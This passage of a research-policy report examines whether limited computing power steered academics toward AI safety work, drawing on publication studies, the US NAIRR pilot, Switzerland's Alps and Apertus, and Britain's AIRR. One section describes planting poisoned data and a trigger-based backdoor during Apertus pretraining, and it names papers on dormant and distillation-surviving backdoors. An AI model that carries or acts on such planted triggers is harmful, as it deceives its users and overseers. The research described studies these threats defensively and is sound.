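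Chen and colleagues also compared research topics. Papers on agents and code models reported high computing capacity, but papers on datasets and evaluation were also well above the overall median. The lowest figures came from older subjects such as syntax, sentiment analysis and discourse structure. A group that only wanted to minimise its computing needs would therefore have had more reason to study syntax than to evaluate models. However, this category covers all kinds of evaluation, and safety tests may need less computing power than the rest.

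Both studies miss research that uses no local GPUs, such as tests of a commercial chatbot through its API. They therefore leave out the safety papers that need the least hardware, along with similar papers on other subjects. Correcting for this would require estimating API spending for each topic. Chen and colleagues point out that papers that use an API still depend on a great deal of computing by the company that runs the model.

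A count of GPUs also doesn't show how long they ran. Four GPUs might run for an afternoon to probe a model or for three months to train one, and both papers would report the same number. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, tried to allow for time by converting the hardware information in about 104,000 conference papers into hours on an A100. They list interpretability among the fields that produce many papers with relatively little computing. This is the best support in the publication records for the idea that some safety research needs unusually little computing.

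But the same list includes model compression and efficiency, which are not safety research and would suit a group with few GPUs just as well. The estimates of hours must also be based on very incomplete information. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that mentioned GPUs, and only 38% gave any indication of running time, number of runs or tokens used. These details were too varied to combine into one measure.

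### Whether computing power buys attention

A shortage could also push academics towards safety by leaving their other work overlooked. Researchers with few GPUs might be able to do ordinary language-model research but get no attention for it, because bigger experiments attract the citations and prizes. They would then have a reason to look for a subject where hardware matters less.

Publication records offer weak evidence that a shortage of computing power pushed university groups towards testing and attacking language models. Among the papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, Chen and colleagues found that the best-equipped fifth had 84% to 90% of the total GPU capacity each year but received only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. About 14.5% of the best-equipped papers were among the most cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1%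 of the others. After adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size, the researchers found that papers with ten times the GPU capacity ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations within their topic and year. GPU capacity explained less than half a percentage point of the variation in that ranking beyond what the other factors explained.

More hardware therefore seems to help a little, but groups with little of it can still do well. Some groups may have given up before publishing anything, and they would not appear in the data. The Conference on Language Modeling has tried to protect small experiments by asking its reviewers to bear in mind that most researchers have no access to large-scale compute. It warns that favouring the few who do would stifle innovation.

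### Growth in research on what goes wrong

In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether research on models' failings had grown faster than the rest of the field. They collected about 246,000 papers from arXiv and leading conferences, dated from January 2022 to March 2025, and selected those whose titles or abstracts contained terms associated with language models. A Llama model then rated each abstract from 0, for no mention of language models, to 5, for a paper entirely about their limitations. The team counted the 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher as research on limitations.

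This research grew faster than language-model research as a whole. By early 2025 it made up more than 30% of papers on language models. At the conferences, the share reached nearly 38% in 2024 before settling at around 35%. Academics and companies were giving a larger share of their attention to what models do wrong.

Only part of this was safety research. Half of the 14,648 papers received a rating of 3, meaning they discussed limitations in some detail but were mainly about something else. The Llama model's ratings agreed with human ones almost as well as people agreed with each other, but they tended to overstate how much a paper discussed limitations. Poor reasoning was the largest topic at the conferences, where the mix of topics stayed fairly stable. The arXiv papers moved towards security risks, alignment and hallucination (a model's tendency to invent facts). Kostikova and colleagues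 sorted the papers by two methods, one of which put 15.9% of the arXiv papers on limitations under security risks. That is about 1,950 papers, or 4% of all the language model papers in the arXiv collection.

Xue and colleagues report a similar pattern in a different set of conferences. Safety and robustness had some of the steepest growth in papers and citations. The share of papers that presented a dataset or benchmark rose from 10% in 2022 to 18% in 2025, although the 2025 figures were incomplete. Xue and colleagues attribute the growth in benchmarks to the rise of language models and greater interest in measuring fairness, ethics and robustness. Benchmarks also became more common for abilities such as mathematical reasoning, so safety alone does not explain the increase.

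These counts combine academic and company papers and do not track individual researchers, so an increase in research on failures could come from established groups that changed direction or from people who had never worked on language models. Movva and colleagues found many newcomers. Half of all first authors in 2023 came from fields of computer science other than language processing. Submissions of language-model papers to arXiv's section on computers and society were also growing rapidly that year, and they increased twentyfold over the whole period.

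Newcomers who had never trained a large language model cannot have given it up because of the cost. Only a weaker form of the shortage explanation could apply to them, in which expensive training drove them out of another field, such as computer vision, or limited what they could do once they started working on language models. Those with a background in security or statistics may have applied what they already knew.

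### Safety research at companies with plenty of compute

If a shortage of compute were the main reason for doing safety research, laboratories with plenty of compute should do less of that research. The best comparison is by Strauss and colleagues, who looked at six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). In the table's adjusted figures, each institution received credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

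| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety and reliability | 795 | 383 |
| All generative AI papers, adjusted | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Share on safety and reliability, adjusted | 12% | 16% |
| Average citations per generative AI paper, adjusted | 22 | 78 |

The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did, the opposite of what one would expect if a shortage of computing power were the only influence. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities, even after the adjustment for authorship. The companies' most influential safety research was on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation, so testing was not a university speciality. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities.

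The gap of four percentage points may not reflect a real difference in research, because companies choose what to publish. A company that publishes its safety research but keeps its work on better training methods secret will appear to devote a larger share of its research to safety than it does. By the adjusted figures, the five companies published about 244 safety papers. If they had also held back around 500 papers on other subjects, a third as many as they published in total, safety would make up 12% of their research, the same share as at the universities. This is quite possible, since Strauss and colleagues note a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024 and cite reporting that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons.

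The results also depend on how safety is defined. Strauss and colleagues included research on bias, privacy and reliability in everyday use, and had a language model classify the papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which supplied some of their company data, used a narrower definition and an earlier cut-off date, and included 80 papers.

Companies also have reasons for safety research that professors do not share. They have to make their products follow instructions, and a dangerous failure could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. Companies could therefore be doing safety research for commercial reasons while academics do it because they lack compute. The comparison still rules out the simplest version of the claim, that researchers work on safety mainly when they lack the compute for anything else.

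Academics may have followed the companies' lead. Movva and colleagues found that joint papers between academics and companies tend to cover topics that companies already favour. Strauss and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that concern about existential risk shaped company research first and later spread to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The six universities they studied are among the best known in the United States, so the figures cannot show whether poorer departments turned to safety more often than richer ones.

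### Chinese universities as a possible test

China may be a useful comparison because some of its researchers seem to have had better access to compute. If a shortage causes the shift to safety, Chinese universities with good access should have shifted less. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese organisations had trained a notable fraction of the large models built outside industry, which they attribute partly to government-sponsored laboratories with unusually generous funding and computing support, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 30.4% of papers with a Chinese institution among their authors were in the top fifth for GPU capacity in their year, the highest share of any country shown.

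None of these studies counts safety papers at Chinese universities, so the prediction remains untested. Their descriptions of the research are too general to replace a count. According to Xue and colleagues, Tsinghua University's characteristic topics between 2020 and 2025 included graph neural networks, making small models imitate large ones, and adversarial training, a method of making models harder to fool. Adversarial training could count as safety research, but it is much older than ChatGPT. Xia and colleagues found that Chinese, American and British language-model researchers shared an interest in reasoning and hallucination, and that Chinese researchers put particular emphasis on models that combine images and text.

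Even a proper count would be hard to interpret. The 30.4% includes papers written by or with Chinese companies, and it describes the GPUs that authors reported, not what a typical professor owns. Funding priorities and publishing habits also differ between countries. A low share of safety papers in China could reflect any of these rather than a better supply of compute.

### Why timing cannot separate scarcity from chatbots

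The compute gap and academic research on language models grew over the same years, but this is almost no evidence that one caused the other. Xia and colleagues counted 503 language-model papers in 2019 and 7,109 in 2024. If the compute used to train frontier models grew fivefold every year over that period, in line with the estimate given earlier, its correlation with the number of papers is 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. The balance of a savings account with a fixed interest rate would have the same correlation with the number of papers, because any two things that grow steadily for six years will appear closely related.

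ACL and EMNLP are similar conferences held at different times of year, so comparing them shows changes over intervals shorter than a year. Hao and colleagues found that papers on large pre-trained models made up almost the same share of both in 2022 (5.8% and 5.9%). The share rose to 12.7% at ACL 2023, though submissions closed within about two months of ChatGPT's release, too early for most researchers to have built a study around it. It was 29.4% at EMNLP 2023, where submissions closed in June 2023, and above 55% at both conferences in 2024.

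University computing cannot have changed much in the few months between those two deadlines, so a sudden worsening of the shortage does not plausibly explain the jump. ChatGPT is a much more likely cause, but Meta also released the first Llama models to researchers in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Some academics may have responded to the publicity and others to the new supply of models they could study. The figures also cover research on language models in general, and safety papers may have followed a different trend.

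The jump does not rule out a shortage of computing power as a cause either, since an existing shortage may have begun to influence people's choices only once there were capable models to test. If so, groups moved when they did because of the new models, but the shortage determined which of them moved and how far. A chart of papers per year would look the same if the shortage had no effect.

The comparison between groups suggested earlier would do more to separate the two, and it amounts to a subtraction:

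effect of the shortage ≈ change in safety share at groups short of compute − change in safety share at well-equipped groups

The subtraction removes the influence of ChatGPT if ChatGPT affected both kinds of group equally, but it may not have. For instance, if the groups with few GPUs were more often computer security groups, they would have had their own reasons to start attacking chatbots. The comparison also requires a record of each group's hardware before the change, but in 2020 about 85% of papers at the three main language conferences did not state both the type and number of GPUs.

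## The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government programme that gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and access to AI models. Its website lists the projects that receive an allocation, with the lead researcher's name, an abstract and the resources awarded. This list could therefore show what groups do when they get more compute, which publication records cannot. But NAIRR's first call was for safety research, so its early awards are poor evidence of why groups chose to work on safety.

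### From task force to pilot

Congress began work on the resource with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which created a task force drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-chaired it. The task force warned in its final report of January 2023, in a passage quoted by CSET, that unequal access to computing power restricted both who could do AI research and which ideas entered the field.

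The task force wanted $2.6 billion from Congress over the first six years, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for resources, mainly computing. According to the reasoning quoted by HPCwire, which covers supercomputing, a group of new suppliers would join every two years at a cost of $750 million, and each supplier would operate for six years. Three such rounds come to $2.25 billion. The remaining $350 million would cover other costs, including the body that ran the programme.

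As of June 2025, Congress had neither fully authorised NAIRR nor funded it, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). The programme exists because President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot. Antypas (2024), who directed the NSF office in charge of the pilot, reports in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* that it opened on 24 January 2024 with 11 federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profit organisations as partners.

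The pilot had no budget of its own for new machines, so it relied on donations and time on existing public supercomputers. Microsoft promised $20 million in credits and NVIDIA $30 million, while OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site. OpenAI reserved its credits for projects on AI safety and societal impact. The cloud company Voltage Park later gave one million hours of H100 GPU time, according to NSF.

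### What an award provides

At first people could apply either for research or for teaching. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes two more options that were available by January 2026. Start-up projects offer a small amount of time on one system for up to three months, with a decision within two weeks. Deep partnerships involve close work with a particular company.

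Applicants for a full research award write a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches the successful projects with machines or credits, sometimes reducing the amount. Applicants who want only government resources can ask to have their applications hidden from the companies, but those who want OpenAI credits cannot. Being visible to the companies might deter a researcher who plans to attack a donor's model, though there is no evidence of how often it does.

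The awards do not include money for salaries or other research costs. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to have existing funding for the research. It also says there is no upper limit on requests.

David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to train models of how proteins interact, according to Bates in the NSF article *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. His allocation gives an idea of the usual scale. The 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier would need 2,800 times as many hours if these were hours on single A100s, or 700 times as many if they were hours on servers with four A100s each.

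The other example is a larger request, which *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) presents as a model for applicants. The request was for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of AI chip, for about 200 training runs. One run took roughly 500 hours on an A100. The 50,000 GPU-hours are 0.36% of what the 70-billion-parameter run would take.

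An award of 50,000 A100-hours is still a lot of compute for a university group. Four A100s running nonstop for a year provide about 35,000 GPU-hours, and the typical respondent to the April 2024 survey could use four GPUs only for days at a time. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, 50,000 A100-hours would be enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 535 billion tokens. If a group with such an award tested finished models instead of training its own, lack of compute would be a less convincing explanation.

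Some awards consist of access to models. Another sample request is for $16,000 in OpenAI credits to run a public data service for a year. At the prices used earlier, that would pay for about 15 runs of the question benchmark or five of the agent benchmark. A group that receives only credits can test commercial models but cannot train one from scratch, so we can infer little from its choice of topic about what it would do with GPUs.

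Reviewers also look for experience. Michael and Middelkoop say that applicants commonly fail to show they have worked at a similar scale before. In one example of a weak application, the applicants wanted 18,000 hours on servers with four A100s, or 72,000 GPU-hours, but their stated experiments added up to fewer than 6,000. These checks are a sensible way to protect scarce machines, but the demand for experience favours groups that continue their present work. A professor who had spent three years testing chatbots and wanted to return to large-scale training would have to show experience that the shortage had prevented the group from gaining. Start-up awards may help, since applicants can use them for trial runs.

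### The first call and its preference for safety

The first call for proposals put "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" ahead of everything else. The NAIRR Pilot instructions gave five examples of suitable aims:

- testing and evaluating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- improving the interpretability and privacy of trained models
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks
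- ensuring that models follow societal values and obey safety guarantees.

These cover most of the shift towards safety research. The call also allowed projects in healthcare, the environment, education and other areas of AI, but as a secondary priority. Applicants had to explain how their work contributed to the theme, and the first review criterion was how well the project fit it. The theme's wording came from the title of Biden's executive order, so the preference probably reflected the White House's priorities more than any view about what academics could do with limited compute.

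Some groups in this round may therefore have chosen safety because it was the best way to get GPU-hours, though this would not be clear from their abstracts on the NAIRR website. The usual argument is instead that groups choose safety because it needs less compute. A shortage would still be part of the cause, but only because the government had attached a condition to the compute it offered.

The call probably led few groups to take up safety research, however. Applicants had about five weeks before the deadline of 1 March 2024. Dillon (2024), in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*, writes that reviewers would assess proposals every two weeks until the resources ran out. This schedule suited applicants with a project ready. Applicants also needed existing funding and had to finish within six months. The call most likely selected groups already doing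 safety research, and perhaps encouraged others to describe their work as safety.

NAIRR also came too late to have started the shift. The number of papers on language models at the main language conferences had already risen sharply in 2023, before the pilot opened. The first round had only 35 projects, while academics were publishing thousands of papers on language models a year. NAIRR could have reinforced the trend at some universities, but it cannot explain it in general.

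The preference did not exclude other subjects, and some applicants evidently obtained compute without turning to safety. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions research on the safety and security of language models, on privacy and on synthetic data. It also mentions mapping permafrost from satellite images, identifying agricultural pests and building a model for aquatic science. The UCSF (2024) announcement of its own first-round awards includes pre-training a language model on clinical notes.

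Demand was much greater than supply. Antypas counted more than 150 submissions to the first call, so fewer than one in four received an award at first. NSF's director said 50 projects had received positive reviews but there were not yet resources for all of them (FedScoop, *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*).

If about 15 projects passed review but received no compute in the first round, a researcher could compare what their teams published afterwards with what the successful teams published. The two sets of teams would have been similar in ability and interests. The groups would be small, and some of the 15 may have received compute later or elsewhere. NSF would also have to release the names of the unsuccessful projects, because the website lists only successful ones. Even so, this comparison would be better evidence about the effect of compute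 than anything in the surveys.

The stated priorities have since changed. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed six focus areas for research. One combined AI methods for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust". The others were automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and workforce training. The list no longer included the word "safety", though testing models for security and trust remained among the suggested uses. Dahan and colleagues gave the same six areas in January 2026.

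If the first call steered groups towards safety, the share of safety projects among both applicants and winners should have fallen once those projects no longer had priority. It should have fallen less if groups chose safety for their own reasons. A researcher could count the awards from the abstracts on the NAIRR website, but only the programme's staff could count the rejected applications. Either count would have to allow for the broader second call in spring 2024, which brought in new kinds of resources and many applicants from other sciences.

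### What the awards have supported

Even before the first awards, most potential users wanted NAIRR for something other than AI research. In early 2024, NSF asked the public how they would use it and received about 1,000 responses. People could give more than one answer. Applying AI to another field was the most common, with 390 mentions, ahead of research on AI itself, with 295, and teaching, with 244.

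*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that by April 2025 people had made over 600 requests and NSF had approved 350 projects. Government agencies provided resources for 266 projects and companies for 172, with some receiving both. Antypas broke down the computing time by scientific field, which is of little help here because a project on jailbreaking and one on new training methods would probably both count as computer science.

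Projects described individually in official announcements and news reports offer a rough alternative. The table sorts 12 of them by main purpose, counting each once. It leaves out teaching projects and subjects mentioned without a particular team or university, except for one nuclear energy project at a university.

| Main purpose | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models, security or failures | Reliability of compressed language models (Utah); defences against backdoors (Washington); memorisation of training data (Southern California and the Max Planck Institute) | 3 |
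| Interpretability | None | 0 |
| Building a general-purpose model | None | 0 |
| Training or adapting a model for another field | Protein interactions (Washington); clinical notes (UCSF); agriculture (Iowa State); epilepsy (Stevens Institute of Technology) | 4 |
| Other applications | Energy-storage materials (Michigan); videos for deaf learners (Illinois); wildfires (Carnegie Mellon); farm robots (Middle Tennessee State); nuclear energy | 5 |

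Five of the descriptions come from Bates and the UCSF announcement, and three more come from Antypas's April 2025 slides. The epilepsy and robot projects appear in Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*. The projects on memorisation and nuclear energy appear in *Current Opportunities*, a NAIRR web page from spring 2026.

Three of the twelve projects, or a quarter, are safety projects, but even if the sample were random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The sample is not random, because press officers like to write about medicine, farming and wildfires, and a study of backdoors is harder to explain to the public. The classification is also debatable, since the memorisation project might count as privacy, copyright or safety research.

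The sample suggests that many recipients never faced a choice between building language models and testing or attacking them. A doctor who wants to detect epilepsy, for example, was not going to build a large language model and would not have turned to jailbreaking for lack of GPUs. Studies of NAIRR should therefore look only at machine learning groups, ideally those that used to train large models.

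The title of the Washington project, *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, implies that the researchers needed models pre-trained in different ways. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and whether someone can remove it may depend on how the model was pre-trained. A group with more compute can study such questions by training models itself. The first section's table lists a return to training as a sign that scarcity had been the cause, but a group could use its new GPUs to train models and still be doing safety research, so GPU-hours alone would not show whether it had changed fields.

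### From a pilot to a lasting programme

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but it continued. OpenMined's *One Year In* counted about 250 research projects, 22 teaching awards and 20 infrastructure projects after a year. By September 2026, NSF put the number of research projects at over 800. The figure of about 900 given earlier includes educators.

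The Trump administration kept the programme but gave it a different purpose. When NSF invited bids in 2025 to run NAIRR permanently, it tied the plan to the White House's AI Action Plan and to American leadership in AI. In September 2026 it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is worth $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). NAIRR's goals still include interpretability, security and trust, along with faster scientific discovery, a larger workforce and wider use of AI resources.

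The new operations centre will run the website, coordinate suppliers, connect computing with data and help users. Its $7 million a year pays for the organisation, whereas the task force had wanted an average of $375 million a year for computing and other resources. Even the centre's whole award, spent on renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, would pay for only about three training runs of the 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison is a little unfair because the government pays for large computers through other budgets, but this award is no substitute for the task force's plan.

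More of the new money for compute may come through state and regional hubs. On 4 August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for partnerships of universities, companies, charities and state and local governments. If all of it were spent on H100 servers at the 2024 price of about $60,000 for two GPUs, it would buy around 3,300 GPUs. They could complete the 70-billion-parameter run in eight weeks, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take them 12 years. In practice the hubs will also spend money on data, staff and training, and partners may add their own funds.

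Researchers still have to find money for the research itself, which has become harder for some. Government Executive reports that NSF began cancelling grants in April 2025 after reviews by the Department of Government Efficiency, and that the cancelled topics included deepfake detection. A year earlier, the Department of Energy had named deepfake detection first when it advertised the pilot's awards. Government Executive does not identify any NAIRR project that lost its grant. But because NAIRR pays only for resources, free GPU-hours would not keep a team going if it could no longer pay its students.

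NSF's ACCESS, another national programme that helps academics get computing time, allocates some of the machines that NAIRR uses. Allen and Taufer point out that its current award ends in 2027. If it closed without a replacement, NAIRR might have to absorb many of its users.

### How far it can close the gap

NAIRR has helped some groups to train models. Feng Liu, who leads the epilepsy project at Stevens Institute of Technology, told Government Technology that training a language model used to take a few weeks on his group's own GPUs and took a few days with NAIRR. He said this helped the group to finish a paper. The robotics researcher at Middle Tennessee State needed more computing power than the whole campus had. These reports come from satisfied users, but they are plausible, because even a modest award can multiply the number of experiments that someone with four GPUs can run in a year.

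The programme looks very different next to a frontier training run. The table compares several amounts of compute with the two runs used throughout, assuming all chips work at 40% of their rated speed.

| Compute | Runs of the 70-billion-parameter model | Runs of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four A100s for a year | 0.0025 | 0.00003 |
| The model request for 50,000 A100-hours | 0.0036 | 0.00004 |
| All the time allocated by mid-2024 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
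| Voltage Park's million H100-hours | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| All 1,360 H100-class GPUs on the 2025 list for a year | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| The Horizon supercomputer for a year | 34 | 0.4 |

CSET estimated that, as of mid-2024, projects had received enough computing time for a total of 3.2 × 10^24 operations at full speed. CSET thought this would probably be enough to train GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 once, but not GPT-4. The estimate excluded 750,000 hours that the programme had not yet assigned to a particular system, so the true total was somewhat higher.

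Most of the pilot's original capacity was also about to be shut down. CSET estimated that the first machines were together about as fast as 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that capacity belonged to Summit, an ageing supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was due to close in October 2024. Researchers could use Summit for only part of the year, and only for projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine. A group that wanted to train a large model there in the summer of 2024 had little time, and had to know already how to run one on thousands of older GPUs.

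Newer GPUs have replaced some of that capacity. The list Michael and Middelkoop presented in September 2025 includes 1,360 GPUs of the H100's generation. No single project could have them all, because they are split among five centres, the largest of which has 608, and NAIRR shares them with other users.

The Texas centre is building a much larger machine, Horizon. Bates writes that it will have 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, the centre's older machine. Multiplying CSET's estimate for Frontera by 100 gives about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a second. At that speed, the whole machine could in principle complete the 70-billion-parameter run in 11 days. These figures are rough, because Bates and CSET may not measure speed in the same way. Antypas expected Horizon to enter service in the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, and the facility to cost about $457 million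 in total.

The best argument for public computing therefore rests on this middle range. A few teams with a month on a large part of Horizon could train models of a size that only companies build today, release all the data and intermediate versions, and let hundreds of other groups study them. Antypas suggested after the pilot's first year that the largest projects might need consortia. Releasing such models would also help interpretability research, since studies of training history like the one on Pythia could use much larger models.

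Training a frontier model would take a different kind of programme. NSF would have to give one team all of Horizon for more than two years to match a single final run of Grok 4's size, not counting the experiments that come before it. Astronomers and climate scientists would have to wait to use the machine. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the model would be far behind the frontier by the time it was finished. Few groups have been able to count on smaller amounts of compute either. Government Technology found that a shortage of GPUs still limited the programme in late 2025, and in January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

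## Other cases in which academics were given computing power

If a shortage of computing power keeps university groups in safety research, some of them should move towards training models once they have enough compute. Most NAIRR awards are too small to test this. Switzerland and Britain have opened much larger machines to academics, and some American universities have bought their own clusters.

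None of these cases is a true experiment, which would assign GPUs at random and compare the researchers who received them with those who didn't. A university that buys a large cluster may already employ professors who want to train models, or may hope to recruit some. Researchers apply with a project in mind, and reviewers choose among them. An increase in training after a cluster opens could therefore come entirely from people who had never worked on safety.

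If a group kept the same research topic after getting more computing power, that would be hard to interpret too. After several years in security research, a group has software, students and a reputation that it would lose by leaving, so it might stay even if it first chose the field because it was short of GPUs.

### Switzerland's national programme

The Swiss AI Initiative is a national programme led by the country's two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. Its researchers use Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. In September 2025 they released Apertus, a language model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with its training data, code and intermediate versions.

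The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same as in the training run worked out earlier. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) puts its training at 6.74 × 10^24 operations, compared with 6.3 × 10^24 by the rule of six. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 GPUs, which would cost about $15 million at the $2.50 an hour used earlier. By these figures, the chips ran at about 32% of their rated speed, so the 40% assumed elsewhere may be a little high. The team expects a repeat to take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, including overheads.

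The launch of Alps triggered the decision to build Apertus, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. This is good evidence that academics will train a large model when they have the means. The academics who built Apertus also wanted a model that was under public control and trained with respect for data owners' rights, and they hoped to help countries that could not build one alone. But they could hardly have acted on these aims without a machine as large as Alps.

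They also needed a lot of people. The Apertus report lists about 100, including engineers from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs Alps. These engineers had to work around a GPU driver bug, fix an operating system fault that crashed machines, and move data to faster storage. An ordinary research group could not have done this even with the same GPUs. A group that receives compute but does not start training large models may lack engineers rather than interest.

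Apertus did not return academics to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 74 times as much computing to train. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. The programme has continued, and version 1.5, released in 2026, adds reasoning, longer context and input other than text, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website.

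Other academics can apply for time on Alps. The Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU-hours in 2026, in small grants of up to 32,000 and large ones of more than 500,000. At the speed at which Apertus was trained, 500,000 GPU-hours would train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens. A group with such a grant can train a serious model, so its choice of topic is better evidence of what it wants to study than the choice of a NAIRR winner with a tenth as many GPU-hours.

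EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* does not require applicants to work on safety. Its call for large projects, which closed in September 2026, listed AI safety as one of nine subjects of particular interest, alongside language models, health, climate and robotics, and accepted proposals on other subjects.

The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* lists 17 large projects, and only two have safety in their titles. Most of the others build models for science, medicine, robotics or language. Two is about 12% of the total, but with so few projects, the data are compatible with an underlying share of anywhere from about 1% to 36%. The mix seems similar among the 107 papers in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Publications & Preprints*. Judging by their titles, about eight deal with attacks, safety, robustness or memorisation, and at least nine deal with training language models. Most of the rest are about vision,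 robots, medicine and the natural sciences.

Swiss academics were given compute with no requirement to use it for safety research, and they used most of it for other work. This does not show that anyone left safety research to do that work. The three leaders of Apertus, Antoine Bosselut, Martin Jaggi and Imanol Schlag, have other papers on the list, mostly about training data and methods. They appear to have already been working on training, which they could now do on a much larger scale.

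### The security researchers at ETH Zurich

ETH Zurich also has groups that specialise in attacking machine learning systems, and one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers was available to them. The evidence suggests that they kept working on attacks. The SPY Lab (Secure and Private AI) still describes its work as designing attacks to find out how badly a system can behave. Its leader, Florian Tramèr, describes his own research on language models the same way in the Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* profile. Tramèr and Martin Vechev, another ETH professor, did get one of the large Swiss compute grants, but it was for COMPL-AI++, a framework for evaluating the safety and legal compliance of language models.

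Three other papers supported by the Swiss grants also continue the attack research. The first is about backdoors that survive when a small model learns from a large one, the second is about an attack on pruning (shrinking a model by removing weights), and the third is about harmful behaviour that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. The three papers share authors, and Vechev is an author of the third.

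The computing power changed how some of these researchers could work. Michael Aerni and Javier Rando of ETH Zurich helped prepare the training data for Apertus, and Tramèr was an adviser. The team added a small amount of artificial text to that data for two sets of experiments.

The first set concerned data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the hope that a model will learn from it. The team made up false facts about Pokémon and wrote 50 documents for each, to see whether they could override the correct information elsewhere in the training data. It also wrote 50 conversations, each included twice, in which the user ends an English question with a particular string of characters and the assistant answers in German. This trigger is modelled on an earlier attack by Rando and Tramèr. If the conversations averaged 200 tokens, they made up about one token in 750 million. The team chose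 harmless behaviours that later training could easily overwrite, and added the poison only during pre-training so that researchers could test whether the behaviour survived the usual later stages.

The second set concerned memorisation. The team inserted random sequences and invented personal details a known number of times. It also used documents about 100 fictional events, repeating some 10, 100 or 1,000 times and holding others back. Researchers can then measure how much a model memorises after a given number of exposures. They cannot do this with a commercial model, because they do not know how often a text appeared in its training data.

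Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain that earlier research on poisoning and memorisation had often suffered because researchers could not carry out complete training runs. In the Swiss case, lack of compute had limited the experiments researchers could do on attacks, but it does not seem to have been why they studied attacks. When a large training run became possible, they used it to study the same subject in more depth.

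Robert West of EPFL leads the second large project with safety in its title. The title proposes a path to safe AI through "student–teacher pretraining". Like the NAIRR project on backdoors, the project shows that academics can train models without leaving safety research.

The ETH case is most consistent with the explanation that groups chose work that suited their existing skills. It is a weak test of the shortage explanation, whose strongest prediction is about groups that used to train large models and gave up. A security group would also have had little reason to train a second Swiss language model while about 100 colleagues were training the first.

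### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national service built around two supercomputers. According to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 GH200s and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel GPUs. At the speed per GPU reached in training Apertus, all of Isambard-AI could repeat the 70-billion-parameter Apertus run in about 46 days.

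In November 2026, the government published an evaluation of AIRR's first phase by the consultants London Economics. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two-fifths of all users said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. Salmon gives no breakdown by research topic, so it is unclear how many of the 414 projects trained language models, attacked them or used them to study something else.

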